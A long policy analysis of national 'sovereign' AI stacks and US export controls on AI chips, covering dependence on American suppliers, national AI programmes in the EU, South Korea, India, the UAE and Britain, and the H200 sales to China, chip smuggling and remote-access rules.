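Suppose that Brazil's health ministry buys an American package to help hospitals read scans and keep records. The ministry builds a data centre and buys the servers outright. American companies supply the cloud software, a closed model, the security services and the hospital application. Real contracts will differ, but this division is generous to the buyer, since under many packages American companies would own the servers too.

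| Layer | What the ministry owns | What it rents | What Washington could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and site | The building and a contract for Brazilian power | Nothing American | Nothing directly |
| Chips and servers | The machines | Repairs and software updates | Replacements, spare parts and updates |
| Cloud software | Nothing | The system that runs the machines | The supplier's service and support |
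| Data | The patient records | Tools for preparing and labelling them | The tools |
| Model | Nothing | Access through the developer's servers | Access, within hours |
| Security | Its own logs and staff | Monitoring and updates | Both, after which protection gets steadily worse |
| Applications | Its own forms and procedures | Licences and support | Licences and support |

The ministry would need Washington's permission before the servers arrived. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for advanced chips going to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet certain reporting conditions. An American cloud company could therefore install chips in São Paulo without this licence, while the Brazilian government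 would need one to own the same chips, which makes it easier for the government to rent chips than to own them. The Qatar agreement also favours American operators, who can receive up to 200,000 of the 300,000 chips, while Qatar's national AI company can receive up to 100,000.

The US government keeps some authority over the chips after delivery. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the ministry may need new American authorisation if it rents spare capacity to a Chinese company, even on chips already installed abroad. The limit is 12 million units of a measure called total processing performance. One Nvidia H100 chip counts for nearly 16,000 units, so the ministry could rent out about 760 H100s before needing authorisation.

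If relations broke down and Washington ordered American companies to stop serving the ministry, the ministry would lose everything it rents. The Atlantic Council reports that allies fear a "kill switch" of this sort. It would require only an order to the suppliers, not a device hidden in the chips. The model would become unavailable first, as Fable 5 did in June. The application might fail the same day if it checks its licence online. The servers would keep running, but without security updates they would become riskier to use each month, and within several years they would wear out or become badly outdated.

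The harm to hospitals would depend mostly on how the ministry had prepared. If it had saved an open-weight model, trained engineers to run it and insisted on an application that works with more than one model, doctors might have a replacement within days, though a slightly worse one. If it had also rented the servers, it would have nothing to run the saved model on. The United States would suffer too, because every other government with an American package would see what had happened to Brazil.

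The location of the equipment matters less than buyers may expect. IFP advises the programme to put resources, where necessary, into packages that address buyers' worries about sovereignty and privacy, for instance by placing the infrastructure in the buyer's country. This would let Brazil keep its patient records within its borders and would satisfy many laws passed in the name of digital sovereignty. But an American company that runs a data centre in São Paulo must still obey orders from the US government, and American courts can require it to hand over records it controls, wherever it stores them.

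## Arguments for and against a country building its own stack

The cut-off of June 2026 showed governments outside the United States and China that they could lose a frontier model overnight, but they disagreed about what to do. In August South Korea's vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, said that export controls were becoming a reality, which made a strong national model more urgent, according to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*. Europeans spoke of a "wake-up call", Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) reported. Yet in mid-September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that Europe did not have to develop frontier technology to get the most out of it, according to mitk.am's *Եվրոպայի առաջնորդները հրաժարվում են առաջատար արհեստական բանականության մրցավազքից* (2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*,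 from the British defence think tank RUSI, had predicted both reactions, with some countries pushing harder for national models and others relying more on open-weight ones.

Both reactions are consistent with the dependence claim, which doesn't settle how much of the stack a state should build. A hospital that worries about power cuts buys a generator rather than a power station, and a state worried about dependence might likewise build a limited backup rather than the whole stack.

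### Protection against a cut-off

The argument for a national stack as protection has three premises: another government might cut the country off, the loss would do serious harm, and nothing cheaper would fill the gap in time.

Two cases from 2025 come closer than the June order to a government singling out one foreign customer. The Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost his Microsoft email account after President Trump put him under sanctions, though Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. Microsoft also suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it, and restored them within days, after Nayara went to court. Neither case involved a frontier model, but both involved the loss of everyday software for political reasons. RUSI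 notes that Microsoft has promised its European customers to fight any government order to suspend its services. But a lawsuit can take weeks, and Anthropic switched off its models on the evening the letter arrived.

The third premise is the weakest. The June restrictions lasted nearly three weeks. Suppose that such an outage costs a country's public services €20 million a day, or €400 million over 20 days, and that there is a 10% chance of one each year. The expected loss is then €40 million a year, so a backup that prevents it is worth buying if it costs less than that per year. A modest set of government servers running an open-weight model might be cheap enough. A frontier programme costing €1 billion a year would cost more than it saved even if an outage happened every year.

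The result changes if the cut-off might last much longer. At €20 million a day, a full year would cost €7.3 billion, and the €1 billion programme would be worth its price if the yearly chance of such a break were about 14% or more. Even then, the programme would have to do something the cheap backup could not. This argument is therefore strongest for a country that could face a long break with its suppliers. India had some experience of this in the late 1980s, when the United States refused to sell it a powerful Cray supercomputer. Indian engineers built their own, the PARAM, by 1991. For a close American ally, the same argument supports little more than a backup.

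### Where the machines stand

A government may also want its AI inside its own borders. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has attracted more computing capacity than most countries of its size. The Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate.

In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit data centres in the Gulf. Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its sites in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's targeting of data centres as a direct way for one state to reduce another's AI capacity. Large data centres are vulnerable to such attacks because they are easy to find and cannot be moved. Customers who kept the only copy of their data in the UAE were worse off after the strikes than those who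 had a second copy in a place like Frankfurt.

Ukraine acted on this reasoning in 2022. Days before Russia invaded, the Ukrainian parliament allowed ministries to keep data abroad, and officials then moved copies of vital registers to foreign cloud servers that Russian missiles could not reach. Estonia keeps copies of its state records in Luxembourg, under Estonian control.

A country has reason to keep its AI computers at home if a foreign supplier might cut off access, but to keep some abroad if a neighbour might attack. The Gulf states face both risks. Several smaller sites and a tested backup in a friendly country would protect them better than one enormous campus, though the campus may still be profitable.

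### Jurisdiction and language

American courts can order American companies to hand over foreign data, which makes relying on those companies a legal problem even in peacetime. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that the company would never hand over French public data without French consent, though he added that it had never done so.

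The Commission's answer is the Cloud and AI Development Act, which it proposed on 3 June 2026, nine days before the American order to Anthropic. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* sets out four levels of assurance for cloud and AI services that public bodies buy:

1. The infrastructure is in the EU.
2. The provider can show that it is independent of countries outside the EU.
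3. The provider also meets criteria for EU ownership, control and staff.
4. The supply chain is fully transparent and under control, with no interference from outside the EU.

Under the proposal, member states would assess what level each critical public service needs, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. The Belfer Center's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package Policy Brief* (2026) estimates that only 1% of public-sector data, such as defence data, would need level 4.

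Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* warns that the rules could push public bodies towards certified providers that can't handle serious AI work. This is a real risk, since European providers' share of the European cloud market has been falling for years, from about 29% in 2017, according to Commission figures cited in Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). But if the strictest level covers so little data, most offices could go on using the services they prefer. The first level has a different weakness, since an American company can meet it by building in Ireland and would still be subject to American courts.

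The jurisdiction argument holds for almost any state that keeps tax, health or police records, though it applies to only a limited part of the data. To act on it, a state needs control over whoever runs the data centre, but it doesn't need a national chip industry or frontier model.

A developer in California also has little commercial reason to collect good texts in a language whose speakers are few or poor, and its model may lack any information about local court decisions. India, whose constitution lists 22 languages, has a better reason than most countries to pay for this work. The Indian start-up Sarvam trained models for these languages on government-subsidised chips. The usual objection is that frontier models improve at many languages without government help. Adapting an existing model is also cheaper for a state than training one. RUSI mentions that Singapore's national programme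 builds on Qwen, an open-weight family from China's Alibaba, and that Latin American countries have a regional model, Latam-GPT. These governments most need good data in their own languages. If they collect it and keep the rights to it, they can reuse it with every new model.

### Economic value and bargaining power

According to Tech Policy Press' *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push Balancing Autonomy With Openness*, the EU says it spends €264 billion a year, mostly on American software and other IT products. Supporters of a European stack want more of that money to stay in Europe. The best-known plan is EuroStack. Francesca Bria and colleagues proposed it in a 2025 report for the Bertelsmann Foundation, which calls for investing about €300 billion over ten years in everything from chips to applications. EuroStack's supporters also want public bodies to favour European suppliers.

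European companies disagree about where the profits in AI will be. Mistral, the leading European developer of frontier models, said it would be a strategic mistake for Europe to settle for applications, because much of the value stays with those who create the frontier technology. Max Junestrand, who runs Legora, a Swedish company that sells AI tools to law firms, thinks pursuing a competitive frontier laboratory now looks like wishful thinking. Each company has a commercial reason for its view, since Mistral wants to sell models and Legora wants to use the best ones. Legora's valuation of about €6 billion, reported by mitk.am, does show that a European company can build a valuable business without its own frontier model.

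Spending on a national stack also doesn't keep all the money at home. South Korea plans to put 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) into a frontier project that begins in 2027. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that 3.9 trillion won of this, or 83%, is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Some of the money will come back, because South Korean companies make much of the memory in such chips, but few countries can count on that. The economic argument is strongest for a country with a large home market or companies that already supply part of the stack. A small country that buys every layer abroad would mostly be subsidising foreign suppliers.

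The bargaining argument is that a customer with an alternative gets better terms, even if it never uses the alternative. But the supplier has to believe the customer could switch. A national model that handles routine office work gives a ministry a real choice for that work, but much less of a choice for finding software flaws, where the best models are far ahead. Open-weight models also weaken the case for building, since they already give every government an alternative.

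### Five programmes in late 2026

| | Public money | Chips | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **European Union** | About €10 billion planned for AI "gigafactories" | 75,000 to 100,000 planned for each of up to seven sites | No state-built frontier model; Mistral is a private company |
| **South Korea** | About 200 billion won at first; 4.7 trillion won proposed for 2027 | About 1,000 for each of three teams; 10,000 newer ones planned | Several open-weight models, third in the world by country |
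| **India** | About 10,400 crore rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years from 2024 | About 38,000, which researchers and start-ups rent at subsidised prices | Sarvam's models, the larger with 105 billion weights |
| **United Arab Emirates** | Mostly investment through state-linked companies | Stargate UAE, under construction | Falcon, an open-weight family from a state research institute |
| **United Kingdom** | Up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit | Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with about 5,400 | No national frontier model yet |

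Among countries trying to build their own stack, South Korea has the strongest results so far. In June 2025 its government launched a competition to build Korean models with about 95% of the performance of the world's best. It lent the teams chips and eliminated the weakest in each round. In August 2026 the best entry scored 47 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, while the world's best model scored 63. OhmyNews reports that this put South Korea third, after the United States and China, and that the gap had narrowed from 19 points in the first round to 16. The Korean model still had about 75% of the top score, and it would have needed 60 to reach 95%.

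Ryu nevertheless said the gap had widened since Anthropic announced Mythos in April, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*. He may have meant models that few people can use, or abilities that the index measures badly. His ministry then planned the much larger frontier project alongside the competition. Critics asked how the two differed, since the competition already aimed at near-frontier performance. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, found the division of work still unclear in October.

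The competition also shows how hard it is for a state to pick winners. In August, the judges eliminated Motif, the start-up with the best model from any country outside the United States and China. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, experts' views of each team's plans for 35, and users' opinions for 25, according to Seoul Shinmun's *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SKT·업스테이지 3파전 압축… 모티프 ‘탈락’* (2026). This weighting is easier to defend if the government wants useful public services than if it wants the most capable model.

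The European Union has larger plans but has made less progress. On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven gigafactories, large data centres for training and running AI. The plan calls for €10 billion from the EU and its members and €20 billion from private investors. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) put the money committed at about €1 billion. Eighteen of the 27 member states have promised about €3 billion more. The Dutch government declined because it had no room in its budget, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*.

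The deadlines have slipped as well. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives bidders for the smaller sites until February 2027 so that governments can finish their budgets. The deadline for the larger sites is now 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. The Commission hopes to choose winners early in 2027, and the winners will have up to 18 months from signing their contracts to start operating. The first gigafactory may therefore open in 2028, three years after von der Leyen announced the plan.

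Britain, by contrast, has spent modestly on computing, but AISI, its testing institute, has earned early access to the most capable American models. The EU had to wait months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026). British companies including BAE Systems and Babcock have announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". RUSI lists this among the efforts that the American restrictions may encourage, but doubts that such efforts will bring genuine independence.

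### Cost and foreign parts

The simplest argument against a national stack is that frontier AI costs too much. In November 2026, 59 European entrepreneurs and scientists, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, complained of Europe's "featherweight budgets". American companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure that year, while the EU had committed tens of billions of euros to its gigafactories, according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026). The group wants larger budgets, but its comparison suggests that even a much larger one might not be enough.

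The Korean competition suggests, however, that a rich country can get a good model for much less than the price of a frontier laboratory. Renting 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for six months costs about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team, according to Seoul Shinmun, and each team had only 768 in the first half of 2026. The companies also spent their own money, and the last few points on an index usually cost far more than the first. Cost is therefore a strong argument against trying to match the frontier, but it is not much of a reason to avoid training national models altogether.

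Extra money doesn't create customers either. People involved in the gigafactory bids said that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays another outlet's reporting. The Commission wants each site to split its capacity equally between training and running models, but these people put actual demand at 30% for training and 70% for running. A state can use an empty data centre itself, but only if its ministries have work that needs one.

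A country that builds its own stack will almost certainly still use foreign chips. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm so that the EU's AI gigafactories can get hardware, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. Critics reasonably question how independent such a stack would be.

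The best reply is that buying foreign chips gives a country time to react if it is cut off. A state that rents a model can lose it within hours, while one that owns chips can use them for several more years. In that time it can negotiate, find another supplier or wait for a new American president. It can also begin to replace foreign chips where the work is easiest. Upstage, one of the Korean teams, has worked with FuriosaAI, a Korean designer of AI chips. Buying foreign chips does little, however, for a country that wants complete self-sufficiency, which even China has not reached.

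### Old models and weaker public services

Because models become outdated quickly, a ministry that spends a year writing a tender and another year training its staff may end up with a model that free ones have overtaken. The larger Korean project is at some risk of this. It is meant to compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models, which Korean companies can already download. If it succeeds, its users may notice little difference, but the country will gain engineers who can train the next model and some protection in case Chinese developers stop publishing theirs.

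For some work, such as sorting letters to a tax office, a model's age hardly matters and the same model can do the job for years. But a team that defends government networks needs a model close to what attackers have, and a year-old national model could leave those networks exposed. A government should therefore be slow to insist on a domestic model for cyber defence, even though this is the work where it most dislikes relying on foreigners.

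A rule that public bodies must buy domestic AI can also make services worse. Clancy and Naugle propose measuring sovereignty by dividing the computing power a nation controls by all the computing power it uses, and doing the same for frontier models. A country could raise its score by giving up good foreign services, even though its patients might then wait longer for scan results. Clancy and Naugle pair this measure with a separate one for total AI power, which would reveal the loss, but a minister who promises only "sovereignty" has no such check.

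Supporters of national models can answer that engineers improve a product when real users complain about it. Korean models already help with government administration and the analysis of court rulings, according to OhmyNews. This argument is convincing if officials are allowed to choose another model when the national one performs worse. It applies mainly to countries such as South Korea, whose models are good enough for ordinary work.

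### Foreign vendors and duplicated projects

Some products with "sovereign" in the name leave a foreign company in control. Martin's *Korea Joins AI Industrial Revolution*, a post on Nvidia's blog, describes South Korea's "sovereign AI" as supported by more than 250,000 Nvidia chips. In Stargate UAE the building is Emirati, but the chips, the operators and the best models will be American. In *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), the European AI Forum asked the European Commission, on behalf of more than 3,000 European AI companies, to guard against a similar result. The concern is fair, though the Forum's members would gain from rules that exclude American rivals.

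A local operator can reduce the problem. In France, the defence company Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's cloud software in French data centres with its own staff. American courts have less power over S3NS than over Google, but S3NS still needs Google's updates, so a long cut-off would harm it. This kind of arrangement suits a country whose main worry is foreign access to its records much better than one that expects to lose American technology altogether.

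Allies may also waste money by all building the same thing. France, Denmark, Poland and the Czech Republic have each promised €100 million towards a smaller gigafactory, Antena 3 reports. One large site might cost less to run than four, but several sites are harder to destroy, and Polish voters may not accept all the jobs going to Germany. Duplication is easier to defend for data centres than for models, because data centres in different countries can back each other up. If two countries' models are both a year behind the frontier, neither country gains much from having its own instead of using the other's.

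### Cheaper ways to reduce dependence

| Course | Helps against | Leaves open | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open-weight models on local hardware** | Sudden loss of a rented model; foreign access to data | New chips and future models | Almost any state with some engineers |
| **Several suppliers** | A dispute with one company, or an order against it | An order that covers all American companies | States on good terms with Washington |
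| **Shared projects among allies** | High costs; attacks on a single site | Delay and quarrels over control | Small and middling states that trust each other |
| **Leverage from one indispensable layer** | Threats from a government that needs the layer | Pressure from a stronger ally | The few states that have such a layer |

Open-weight models on local hardware offer the most protection for the money, as long as a government prepares before it needs them. The government can keep its model up to date only while others keep publishing good ones. Most of the best open-weight models now come from China, so a ministry that wants to depend less on Washington may come to depend more on Chinese companies' choices.

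Using several suppliers would have been enough in June 2026, because Lutnick's letter covered two models from one company, and a ministry that could switch to OpenAI could have kept working. It might not be enough next time. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes access to frontier models as at the mercy of Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government. A second supplier protects against political risk only if it answers to a different government. That could mean Mistral or a South Korean company, even if its model is somewhat worse.

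Countries can divide the cost by building together, though the EU's experience shows that this is difficult. Eighteen member states have agreed to buy computing time from the gigafactories together, so countries like Latvia and Croatia could use machines they would never build alone. But the bidders have had to wait for national budgets, and most of the EU's own money for the project depends on its 2028 to 2034 budget, which governments have yet to agree on. If the machines are in one country, the others also have to trust that its government won't keep them for itself in a crisis. The Atlantic Council recommends including the United States through "allied AI stacks" that combine American and allied products, because it expects allies to resist a purely American one. This would give allies a larger share of the work but would not remove the risk that worried them in June.

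Very few countries can take the last course. The Netherlands, with ASML's machines, and South Korea, with its memory chips, could in theory answer an American cut-off with one of their own, but the pressure has come from the United States, as the Dutch limits on ASML's sales to China show. Both countries rely on the United States for their defence, and a ban on sales to American customers would hurt their most valuable companies first. Their position is more useful for quiet negotiation, for instance over guaranteed access to models, than for threats. Britain's testing institute gives it a milder influence, but American companies are not obliged to keep showing the institute their models.

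## Whether to withhold AI chips from rivals or sell to them

The US Commerce Department tightened its limits on selling AI chips to China in October 2023 and loosened them in January 2026, giving much the same reason both times. The department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that national security requires the United States to keep its leadership in science and technology. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it called case-by-case approval of sales to China "necessary to ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence".

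The two policies assume different things about what happens when Chinese developers can't buy American chips. Supporters of withholding chips think a shortage of compute limits how good Chinese models can be, and that Chinese substitutes will come too slowly to make up for it. Supporters of selling think customers who build on American chips find it hard to switch, and that a ban sends their money to Huawei, which uses it to make better chips. The US government has switched between these policies often enough since 2022 to test some of these assumptions.

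### What the rules measure

The US controls on AI chips began on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cited China's "military-civil fusion", a strategy of putting civilian technology to military use, as justification. The first rule covered chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but kept the computing power, and legally sold them in China. DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1.

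In October 2023 the bureau dropped the test of link speed and relied mainly on *total processing performance* (TPP):

**TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used**

A chip can work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. The score multiplies the chip's speed by the length of the numbers in bits, which largely cancels this out, so a manufacturer can't change the score much by quoting the speed for a different kind of number. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. On 16-bit numbers it is half as fast, and its score is the same. The H200 has the same processor and therefore the same score. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, performs about 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 2,368.

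Exporting a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China required a licence, which the bureau presumed it would refuse. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold, and Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, is just over it at 4,992. A second tier of the rule covered some weaker chips, starting at a TPP of 2,400 for those with enough performance per unit of area. The H20 fell just short of this lower threshold.

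TPP leaves out *memory bandwidth*, the speed at which a chip can read data from its memory. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes. The chip has to read all the weights to produce each *token* (a word or part of one). An H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can produce at most 57 tokens a second for a single user. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second and can produce up to 48 tokens, so the H20 is faster at this task even though it has less than a sixth of the H100's computing power. An H200 reads 4,800 gigabytes a second and can produce up to 69 tokens.

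Computing power matters more in training, and also when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip then reads the model's weights once for all of them. A limit on total processing performance (TPP) alone therefore restricts training much more than it restricts the use of trained models.

The table adds Huawei's Ascend 910C, with figures from *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*.

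| Chip or limit | TPP | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| **Threshold set in October 2023** | 4,800 | None |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,032 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| **Ceiling for case-by-case review, January 2026** | 21,000 | 6.5 |
| Nvidia B200, of the newer Blackwell generation | 36,000 | 8.0 |

### The diffusion rule and the H20

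A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may buy or rent one in a third country. The 2023 rule therefore extended licensing to many other countries, though the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would approve most sales there unless the buyer had a Chinese parent company. The Biden administration went much further in January 2025, in its last days in office, with the AI diffusion rule, which also controlled some model weights. The bureau wanted to regulate the spread of advanced models and large chip clusters worldwide.

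The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could buy nearly as many chips as they liked. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained shut out. Every other country, from Poland to India, was limited to 790 million TPP up to 2027, the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. Companies could get permission to exceed this limit by meeting security conditions. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count toward the limit, and Anthropic asked the Trump administration to lower this threshold.

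The tiers would have kept most of the world's largest AI clusters in the United States and a few allied countries. They would also have shown more than a hundred governments that Washington did not fully trust them, even though it wanted them to depend on American technology. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded the tiers only in November 2026, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Because the limits were never enforced, it is unknown whether they would have reduced smuggling or driven customers to Huawei.

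The administration meanwhile reversed its policy on the H20. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that exporting the chip to China now required a licence, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then the Chinese authorities had summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the chip, and they later discouraged companies from buying it.

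The reversals did lasting damage to the case for selling, because a buyer will build its business on a foreign chip only if it expects to get the next one. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Emerging Technology Observatory's study of the Chinese debate about the H200, reports that supporters of buying the chip warned that China would otherwise fall well behind the United States. Opponents cited the H20 as proof that Washington can withdraw access soon after granting it.

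### The decision to sell the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 and AMD the MI325X to China in return for 25% of the proceeds, according to JD Supra. The January 2026 rule put this into effect, moving chips below both ceilings in the table from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. The TPP ceiling of 21,000 is just above the MI325X's score of about 20,900.

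The conditions were strict on paper. Sales of a product to China could not exceed half its sales to customers in the United States. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites an estimate that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s in the United States, which would allow roughly 1 million for China. An American laboratory had to test samples from every shipment. Buyers had to check who used the chips remotely, and sellers had to certify that the exports would not make any American customer wait longer. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government collects its share as a tariff when chips made in Taiwan enter the United States on their way to China.

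Trump presented the policy as good for jobs and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau statement (2026) that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued for months that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, agreed that the ban had been "achieving exactly what China wanted". It added that the H200 belongs to a design family from 2022, so China would get good American chips but not the best.

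Critics answered that a developer short of the best chips can use more of the second best. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) calculated that Chinese laboratories could use H200s to build training supercomputers as powerful as American ones for about 50% more money. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters still ran mainly on chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. The paper projected that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much AI compute as China from chips made in 2026. With unlimited H200 sales, the projected ratio fell to between 1.2 and 6.7.

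These ranges are wide because they depend on how many chips China would buy and how much American developers could use the newest chips' faster 4-bit arithmetic. But they show why the quantity sold matters at least as much as the model of chip. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise argued that the real choice was between selling a few hundred thousand H200-class chips and selling several million. The smaller number would relieve a shortage, while the larger would let China serve many more customers and run many more experiments.

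The Institute for Progress also doubted that Nvidia could honestly certify that American customers would lose nothing. The H200 competes with every leading American AI chip for at least one of three scarce inputs: advanced wafers, fast memory and the process that packages them together. If TSMC's factories are full, a chip made for a Chinese customer takes the place of one for an American customer. Unlike ITIF's argument, which is about Nvidia's sales, this one is about the total number of chips in America, and it holds only while the factories are full.

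### What China did with the offer

Beijing turned away most of the chips. In January 2026 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said China was "rejecting" the H200, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the more than 800,000 chips the Commerce Department had approved for Chinese buyers by 11 May had shipped by then. In mid-July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

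In August Beijing began approving imports of Nvidia's H200 chips by ByteDance and Tencent case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that the US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, and that each had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. This let Chinese companies use some foreign chips without opening the Chinese market to Nvidia.

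The later figures are hard to reconcile. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed Hopper sales to China for the quarter ending on 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) relays Reuters reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. At roughly $23,500 per chip, the price implied by Anthropic's figures for the H100, $2.4 billion would pay for about 100,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost about $14 billion. Sales in other quarters or unsold stock might explain part of the difference, but the Hong Kong figure needs better evidence.

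Nvidia has since stopped shipping these chips to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, confirmed this on 17 November without giving a reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused deliveries even before then, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

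American officials' checks on buyers also looked weaker than the rule promised. Commerce had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. Another approved buyer, New Matrix, gave an address in an industrial park near Beijing where New York Times reporters found an empty building, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. These reports raise doubts about whether officials could refuse a bad buyer, as a policy of controlled sales requires.

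### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers have had other sources of chips, including smugglers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The range is wide because little is known about the trade, but smuggling that year may well have brought in a larger number of advanced chips than licensed H200 sales did in the first half of 2026.

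The most prominent case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer accused of helping Chinese companies get restricted chips. Commerce Department agents investigated it for months. According to a New York Times report cited by Lau and colleagues, Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and the case then passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them.

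Renting was easier than smuggling because it was mostly legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security had long advised that export rules did not cover services that provide computing power, since the provider ships nothing to the user. A Chinese company could therefore train a model on chips in Malaysia that it could not lawfully import. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 was meant to stop this. It requires a data centre to get a licence before renting more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to Chinese companies. It counts linked data centres as one and covers customers who train models on behalf of Chinese companies. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

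Companies can probably get round part of the rule. A Chinese developer might rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres and use them to answer customers' questions. Training a frontier model that way would be much harder, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays.

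The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data centre revenue the following year. Part of the loss would come from the new licences for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries. The forecast loss is several times what Nvidia would earn in a year from licensed sales to China at October's rate, which suggests that people arguing about the H200 overlooked much of the trade.

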